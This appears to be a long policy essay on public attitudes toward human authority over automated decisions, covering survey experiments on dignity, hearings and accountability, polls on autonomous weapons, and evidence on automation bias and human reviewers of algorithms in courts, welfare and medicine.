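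This gives advocates of the human-authority norm some encouragement, because people want a human involved and a government can satisfy them without giving up its software. But if a glance at the file reassures people as much as a careful review does, public opinion will not stop officials from keeping only the appearance of human authority. The researchers call this danger "human-washing". Courts or inspectors would have to detect it, which is a reason to choose a host norm that they already enforce.

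The final human decision closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In an earlier summary of the research, ACLE (2025), an Amsterdam centre for law and economics, reported that Black participants saw a smaller difference between robot and human courts to begin with. One possible explanation is that people who trust human judges less are less reassured by a judge's approval. Whatever the reason, a campaign that presents the human decider as the obvious safeguard may fail to persuade some of the people with most to fear from a bad decision.

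### Reduced to a percentage

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city and asked them to think aloud about automated decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. One participant complained that a system ignored a man's actual ability and was "reducing a human being to a percentage", the phrase researchers quote most often about dignity and algorithms. Others called such decisions impersonal, or disliked having no chance to negotiate.

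Campaigners use almost the same language about weapons. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes a 2024 warning from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots about technology that reduces targets "to data points".

The interviews show that ordinary people arrive at something like the Kantian object formula on their own. They cannot show that a human decider would have satisfied these people, because every decision in the study was automated and unfavourable. The remark about percentages was also an objection to judging someone by statistics about others, which a bank clerk could also do with a printed table. Binns and colleagues then surveyed 325 people online, and another 65 in a follow-up, but mainly about styles of explanation. They had dropped some standard survey questions about how considerately a decider treats people, partly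 because these made little sense when the decider was a computer.

A later experiment did compare human and AI deciders. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) asked 478 North Americans to imagine being patients. In some scenarios they received a diagnosis, and in others a decision about whether they would get a scarce kidney or ventilator. The decider was either a healthcare professional or an "AI healthcare app". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the decider had dehumanized them, using statements such as "treating me as if I were an object". They also rated how respectfully it had treated them, answering questions that included some about dignity.

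| What happened to the patient | Dehumanizing: human | Dehumanizing: AI | Respectful: human | Respectful: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a diagnosis | 2.50 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Received no diagnosis | 2.78 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Got the kidney or ventilator | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Did not get it | 3.01 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

Participants found the AI more dehumanizing whatever the outcome. They rated an AI that granted the kidney or ventilator as more dehumanizing (3.31) than a human who refused it (3.01). This is the best experimental evidence that some of the objection does not depend on getting a bad result.

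The scores for respect show the opposite pattern. An AI that granted the treatment scored 3.37, and a human who refused it scored 3.06. The difference between human and AI was small enough to be due to chance for kidneys and ventilators, but not for diagnoses. Stopping a disability payment is more like refusing a kidney than diagnosing an eye disease, so a claimant may care more about the money than about who made the decision. *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found that both the decider and the outcome of personnel decisions affected how respectfully people felt treated.

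There are reasons to be cautious about the dehumanization scores. "App" sounds inferior to "professional", which may have lowered the AI's ratings. Participants did not learn how often either decider was right, so some may have assumed that the app made more mistakes. And people who agree that a machine treats them like an object may mean little more than that machines are mechanical.

It is also uncertain which decisions people find undignified. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, in which Americans thought algorithms were as fair as managers at scheduling work but less fair at hiring and evaluating people, partly because being evaluated by a machine felt dehumanizing. On that evidence, a dignity norm could sensibly be limited to decisions that judge a person. But the people who read about John Smith penalized the algorithm about as much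 over a smudged camera lens as over a prison sentence.

### Mistakes, commanders and dignity in war

In polls, the most common objection to autonomous weapons is moral. Ipsos, polling for Human Rights Watch, has found that about 61% of people across many countries oppose the weapons. In its 2020 survey, about two-thirds of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% agreed that they would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. Based on these figures, dignity looks like the most effective message, and accuracy looks like the least effective.

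The political scientist Michael Horowitz warned in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so a simple poll question cannot separate the two attitudes. People also find it hard to put moral attitudes into words. In Horowitz's own survey experiment, opposition weakened substantially when participants read that autonomous weapons would be more useful than the alternatives.

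Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka came closest to testing the main arguments together, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. They asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-approved operation against insurgents. The scenario had five versions, which varied each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the military leadership accepted responsibility for civilian deaths. A follow-up survey measured the same people's sensitivity to violations of human dignity.

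Participants were generally reluctant to use the autonomous drone, but many changed their minds when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Putting responsibility on the commanders made no detectable difference. People who worried about dignity were somewhat more likely to oppose the weapon, though the evidence was limited. Accuracy had the largest effect, although it was the least popular reason in the poll.

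This does not quite refute Rosert and Sauer, because the researchers measured people's concern for dignity but never gave anyone an argument from dignity. A good one might still persuade people. The result for responsibility can be read in two ways. Participants may not have cared much about accountability, or they may have cared but doubted that a commander can properly answer for a choice the machine made. Campaigners who say that responsibility requires control would prefer the second reading, but the experiment does not show which is correct.

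Other experiments suggest that better performance would not remove the objection entirely. In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked this even when the decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. The aversion eased when the machine only gave advice or when people thought it more expert, but it was hard to eliminate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this work as evidence that people often reject algorithms in such fields even when the machine agrees with humans and gets good results.

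The findings are consistent with each other if opponents are a mixed group. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, cite recent work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey that distinguishes people with a moral conviction about life-and-death decisions from people whose opposition depends on results. A more accurate weapon would win over many in the second group but would not change the minds of those in the first. A campaign based on accuracy could therefore have more supporters now, while one based on dignity could keep more of its supporters as machines improve. The published studies give no reliable estimate of how many people are in each group.

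Jungherr and colleagues also had Ipsos survey 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal advice to killing without human control. People who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous killing, but this belief was only weakly related to their views of the other uses. General optimism about AI predicted support much better. If appeals to dignity persuade people only about machines that kill on their own, a norm based on dignity would have a clear boundary but would leave out software that picks targets for a human to approve.

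### Why a reason might resonate

In *International Norms, Moral Psychology, and Neuroscience* (2021), Richard Price, who had earlier given grafting its name, and Kathryn Sikkink concede that scholars still cannot satisfactorily explain why some norms win out over others. They suggest looking for answers in how people form moral judgements, but they offer a research agenda rather than a tested explanation.

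According to an influential idea in moral psychology, people often react first and find reasons afterwards. This could explain why polls and experiments rank the arguments so differently. Someone who feels uneasy about a killer robot and has to choose a reason from a list may pick the most serious-sounding one, even if a lower error rate would have removed the unease. It would also mean that attaching a new norm to an old principle works more by making the new case feel like the old one than by proving that the principle covers it. The comparison between landmines and gas may have worked this way.

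Dignity seems well suited to supporting a norm of human authority over AI, because people already feel that a machine has no mind with which to consider them. The appeal of a hearing may rest instead on ordinary conversational manners. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite studies in which people treated computers politely and responded to their flattery, although they knew that no one was there. The same habit may explain why people feel somewhat heard by a machine. As machines become better at conversation, the public may find due process a weaker reason for having a human decider.

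Accountability may do badly in these experiments because participants are asked about it before anyone has been harmed. People usually most want to hold someone responsible after a disaster, when there are victims. In 2015, few Australians would have cared much who was responsible for income averaging, but by 2023 many were angry about it. Responses to a story about a planned drone strike may therefore understate how much people come to care about blame.

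### The experiment nobody has run

Apparently no experiment has compared dignity, the right to be heard and accountability as arguments for the same rule. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka left out hearings and did not vary dignity, while the court experiments left out both dignity and accountability. Comparing results across these studies is unreliable because a point on a scale of how fair a judge is does not measure the same thing as a preference between two drones.

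The missing experiment would start with a single rule, for example that a human must decide before an office stops a disability payment. One group would read only the rule. Each of the other groups would read it with one argument, from dignity, the right to be heard or accountability, all of similar length and quality. To test whether linking the rule to an established norm adds support, each argument would need two versions. One would cite the norm ("courts have refused for centuries to condemn anyone unheard"), and the other would make the same point as if it were new. If the first version won no more support than the second, any benefit would come from the argument and not from the link to the older norm.

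The margins of error in the bail experiment imply that individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.8 points. With that much variation, a study with these seven groups would need about 1,250 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two messages. That is about 8,750 people in total, close to the size of the nine-country survey.

Half the participants should also learn that the machine makes a third as many mistakes as the officials. That would show which argument stays persuasive as machines improve. However, detecting a difference in how much two messages weaken would take roughly four times as many people as detecting an equally large difference between the messages' effects. The researchers should then show everyone the argument about cost and growth that ministers used in Brazil and Britain, and repeat the questions a few weeks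 later.

Studies would also need to vary the rule, since people may support "a human decides" and "a human can review" equally without noticing the difference. A separate sample of officials and legislators would be worthwhile, because voters seldom choose the words of a statute, and the lawyers who removed ethics from the Geneva text may respond to quite different arguments than the public does.

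### Differences between countries, and what governments do

Most of these experiments used American participants, so they provide little evidence about whether a host norm is accepted in many traditions. The weapons research is the main exception. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the test of targeting risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk affected people in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no difference, which counts against the suspicion that earlier studies had inflated support by using terrorists as targets. Chinese participants were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

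The German participants apparently cared about error rates no less than others did, although Germany put dignity in the first article of its constitution. One might expect them to have cared less if that article had led them to see automated killing mainly as a matter of principle. The experiment did not test an argument from dignity, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that a norm can be supreme in a country's law without dominating how its people judge a new weapon.

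In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, fully autonomous killing was the least popular of six military uses of AI in all nine countries, including the United States and China. This agreement across countries favors a norm of human control over lethal force, but a use can rank last without provoking much opposition. The researchers call public opinion "conditionally permissive", meaning that people accept most military AI and are uneasy mainly about machines that kill on their own. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they thought it would be dangerous for their country to fall behind.

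Public opinion has been a poor predictor of what governments adopt. About 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in an earlier survey by Charli Carpenter, but American delegates still helped remove the human review of targets from the Geneva text. Opinion can influence the people who advise governments. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that public opposition makes military officers more cautious about recommending force. But a minister is unlikely to lose an election over a loosely held opinion about a weapon that voters rarely think about.

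Organised opinion seems to have more influence. The British government kept a right to human intervention after most respondents to its consultation defended human review. People who answer consultations on data protection are not a cross-section of the public. These respondents knew which safeguard they wanted to keep and could explain what people would lose without it.

Support for a norm can also weaken when people feel threatened. Jungherr and colleagues report that people in Europe who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. One of the countries they surveyed, Finland, had given notice six months earlier that it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

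## Working systems: what human reviewers do once the rule exists

A human judge who barely looks at a case may satisfy the public, so the effect of the human-authority norm depends on what reviewers do. Researchers have studied many reviewers who were shown a computer's answer, and found that some follow it too readily while others overrule it often and badly.

### What the policies assume

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that an official or judge may depart from the machine's advice. Only seven require the human's part to be "meaningful", and none defines the word, though they suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the system, understand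 how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

Green objects that policymakers rarely checked whether people can do the review they require. An agency usually adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction. Green also thinks a review requirement can do harm by making a poor system look safe enough to use. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court worried that COMPAS might be wrong or biased, but relied on judges to correct it without evidence that they could.

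### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. It can lead someone to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on radiologists reading mammograms. The 27 participants examined each image and rated it, with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

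Other people resist bad advice better. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), American military cadets followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, and members of the public about 18%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many experiments exaggerate automation bias by hiring online workers, who have no stake in the task and want to finish quickly. The studies it collected found much weaker bias, or none, among experts doing something close to their real job, though the radiologists are an exception.

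Reviewers also catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped numbers, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Errors in benefit decisions are often of the second kind. For example, a reviewer has to know something about multiple sclerosis to see that a model has wrongly treated a good month as a recovery.

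Dignity gives little protection here. The object argument requires somebody to consider the claimant as an individual, but a reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer may sincerely believe they have done that even if they haven't. The radiologists presumably thought they were judging the mammograms for themselves. A signature on a file doesn't show an inspector or a court how carefully the reviewer considered the case.

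### Reviewers who overrule the machine

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research, most of it American, on risk scores in criminal courts. It finds that judges often override the scores, which have at most modest effects on decisions. It finds no sign of over-reliance so far.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best tests, conducted at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions differed from the formula's recommendations in about 30% of cases when the judge didn't see them and about 25% when the judge did, but seeing them made the judge no more accurate. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge,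 mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released.

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, an algorithm usually made better pretrial release decisions than the judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. But one judge in ten beat the algorithm, and these judges also treated white and non-white defendants more equally. They seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while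 on release.

Results outside the courts are no more encouraging. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied caseworkers who assign unemployed people to support programmes with an algorithm's advice. When caseworkers didn't follow the advice, fewer people found work, and places went less reliably to those most at risk of staying unemployed. *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it.

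Discretion can also make decisions more or less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites a study from Kentucky, where judges ignored advice to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect reduced a racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations.

Most of these reviewers don't simply sign whatever the machine produces. They meet the strictest version of the human-authority norm in practice as well as on paper, and some of the people they decide about are worse off as a result. People who defend the norm on grounds of dignity can accept this, since their argument is meant to hold even when the machine decides better, but the result is harder to defend to a low-risk defendant who is in jail because of someone else's crime.

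### A reviewer with 1,000 decisions

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, corrects 10 of the 50 errors, and wrongly reverses 19 of the 950 correct decisions. That leaves 40 of the machine's errors plus 19 of hers, so the total rises from 50 to 59.

She is not a careless reviewer. She reverses 20% of the wrong decisions and only 2% of the right ones, so she can clearly tell them apart to some extent. But there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, which gives her many more chances to do damage than to help. If *e* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones she corrects and *w* the share of right ones she reverses, then review reduces errors only when

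*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

When 5% of the machine's decisions are wrong, the reviewer improves on it only if she is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. She is only ten times as likely. The threshold rises as the machine gets more accurate. If 2% of its decisions were wrong, she would need to be more than 49 times as likely.

More time might help a reviewer, but only if she uses it well. After controlling for other differences between people, Beck and colleagues found that those who spent longer on the task caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct answers. Participants chose their own pace, so these results may partly reflect the kind of person who works slowly rather than the extra time. In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the evidence on time pressure ambiguous.

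Sending the reviewer only disputed cases is more promising. Suppose 100 people complain, including 30 of the 50 who got a wrong decision. To correct more errors than she introduces, she then needs to be only about two and a third times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, and she already does much better than that.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Errors at the end |
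|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Checks all 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| Checks all 1,000 with more time, and only her corrections double | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Checks all 1,000 with more time, and both figures double | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| Checks 100 disputed cases | 6 | 1 | 45 |
| Checks 100 disputed cases with more time, and both rates double | 12 | 3 | 41 |

The extra time does some good here, although it did harm when she checked everything. It makes her more inclined to reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

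Real disputes also seem to contain a high proportion of bad decisions. In 2024, patients and doctors in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the American health scheme for older people, appealed only 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part.

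As in the disability office, review on request does not help people who never complain, and here that is 20 of the 50. The reviewer will also rarely see a mistake in someone's favour, because whoever gained from it has no reason to report it.

A Medicare pilot called WISeR deals with the first problem by sending every refusal to a clinician, whether or not anyone appeals. Companies have used AI to assess requests for certain treatments in six states since January 2026. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests initially refused, so they were plainly not just confirming refusals. The figures cover one state and a short period, and they don't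 show whether the physicians were right.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that human oversight depends on how cases are chosen for review as well as on the reviewers' competence. If the AI chooses them, reviewers never see the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to find mistakes in American food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by checking flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary checks of other cases raised the number to 25.

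Due process directs human reviewers to the cases where they are most likely to help, an advantage that has little to do with respect for persons. People who receive notice of a decision and the reasons for it can see that they have something to dispute, and their complaints show reviewers which cases to examine. A rule that a human must look at every file also has reviewers work on the cases where they are most likely to do damage.

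### Hearings before a machine

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which settles disputes privately for parties who agree to stay out of court, launched an "AI arbitrator". It handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises them, and each party confirms that the summary is accurate. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a ruling with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it. In early tests, this process made cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper.

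In one respect this is a better hearing than many humans give, because the AAA's parties can correct a misunderstanding before anyone rules on the case. Someone who argues before a judge often can't tell whether the judge understood the argument until the judgment arrives, when it is too late to explain it again.

But a party who confirms a summary confirms only that the system recorded the argument. The draft ruling would show whether the system gave the argument proper weight, but the parties never see it. The human arbitrator does see it, and so begins with a finished answer, as the radiologists did. The AAA trains its arbitrators to review the system's analyses, which may help. The parties are also businesses that chose this procedure to save money, whereas a person who has lost a disability payment rarely gets to choose who hears the appeal.

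Few studies have tested language models as judges so far. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a language model would have made worse bail decisions than the judge in Dane County. The model dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result provides little evidence about current ones, and predicting whether someone will miss a court date is a different skill from weighing arguments. In 2025 the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had largely been swayed by sympathy rather than precedent.

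If a hearing is meant to apply the law to the facts, the model arguably did that better than the humans. The humans were arguably better at responding to a party's appeal for sympathy, which matters if hearings are also meant to allow such appeals, but a defendant who makes a poor impression may not benefit from this.

If a machine can take in a submission, restate it to the party's satisfaction and change its answer when the argument is good, the hearing argument can no longer reserve the first hearing for humans on the ground that machines don't listen. The better ground is authority, because someone must have the power to grant an exception or decide a case that nobody foresaw when they wrote the rule. A machine might fully understand the request, but a legislature has good reason not to give software the power to depart from its laws. This reserves appeals and unusual cases for humans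 and leaves most routine hearings to machines.

The AAA makes a similar division for a different reason. It keeps disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts away from the system for now, but may extend the system to other kinds of cases as the technology matures.

### The person who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the person overseeing it can be blamed even if they had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and those who supplied it. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of its flight, but American regulations make the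 pilots responsible throughout.

Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. Although the police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, he blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

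The detective could have investigated further before the arrest, but the decisions to buy the system and to keep using it despite its record were not his. A reviewer in an office may have even less control. Someone who has to sign 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and can't fairly be held responsible for a mistake that takes an hour to find.

Blame can also shift from the official to the system. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that advice to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The likely explanation is that judges expect less blame for a released person's crime if the system recommended the release. If officials expect more blame for wrongly overruling the system than for wrongly following it, holding them accountable encourages the deference that review is supposed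 to prevent.

Attaching a rule about reviewers to accountability is therefore risky. Accountability guarantees that someone will be named as responsible for the decision, and the easiest person to name is the most junior one involved. Robodebt had a different fault, which was that senior people had the power to stop it and did not use it.

### Three failures and their remedies

The same office can have a reviewer who adds no judgement, a hearing in which no human listens, and a person who is held accountable but has no control. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

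The obvious remedies aimed at reviewers have done poorly. Green cites evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Explanations of the machine's answer do not reliably help either, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they can increase trust in wrong advice. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants, but it had no clear effect. They also found that people made fewer corrections, both good and bad, when they had to supply the right figure themselves. An office that demands a written justification for every override should expect the same.

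Asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's has worked better in experiments, though it loses much of the time the machine was meant to save. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested another approach, using AI to help with the checking, on cases in which the defendant never responded and someone had to check whether the claim met the legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the documents were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster than those without it.

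When no human hears a case, the AAA's safeguards are the parties' consent, a summary they can correct and a human who issues the ruling. The Medicare pilot requires a clinician to review each refusal, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the clinician is reviewing. EFF, a digital rights group, has sued for records because so little is known about the AI systems involved. The AAA could easily improve its procedure by showing the parties the draft ruling and letting them reply. Their replies would give the arbitrator at least two documents that the AI had not written or summarised.

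Giving the answerable person real control depends mostly on law and organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes tracing, a test of whether a system's behaviour leads back to a human who understood it and could influence it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, an agency cannot escape the rules for high-risk systems by inserting a person who has no power to overturn the result. But the EU has postponed the duties for most of these systems, including those that assess benefit claims, from August 2026 to December 2027.

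Green would move responsibility to the people who choose the system. Before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval. Agencies could still write optimistic reports, as Canadian departments can when they score their own systems. But in Detroit, the police chief would have had to defend a 96% error rate before the arrest, and could not yet have blamed a detective's sloppy work.
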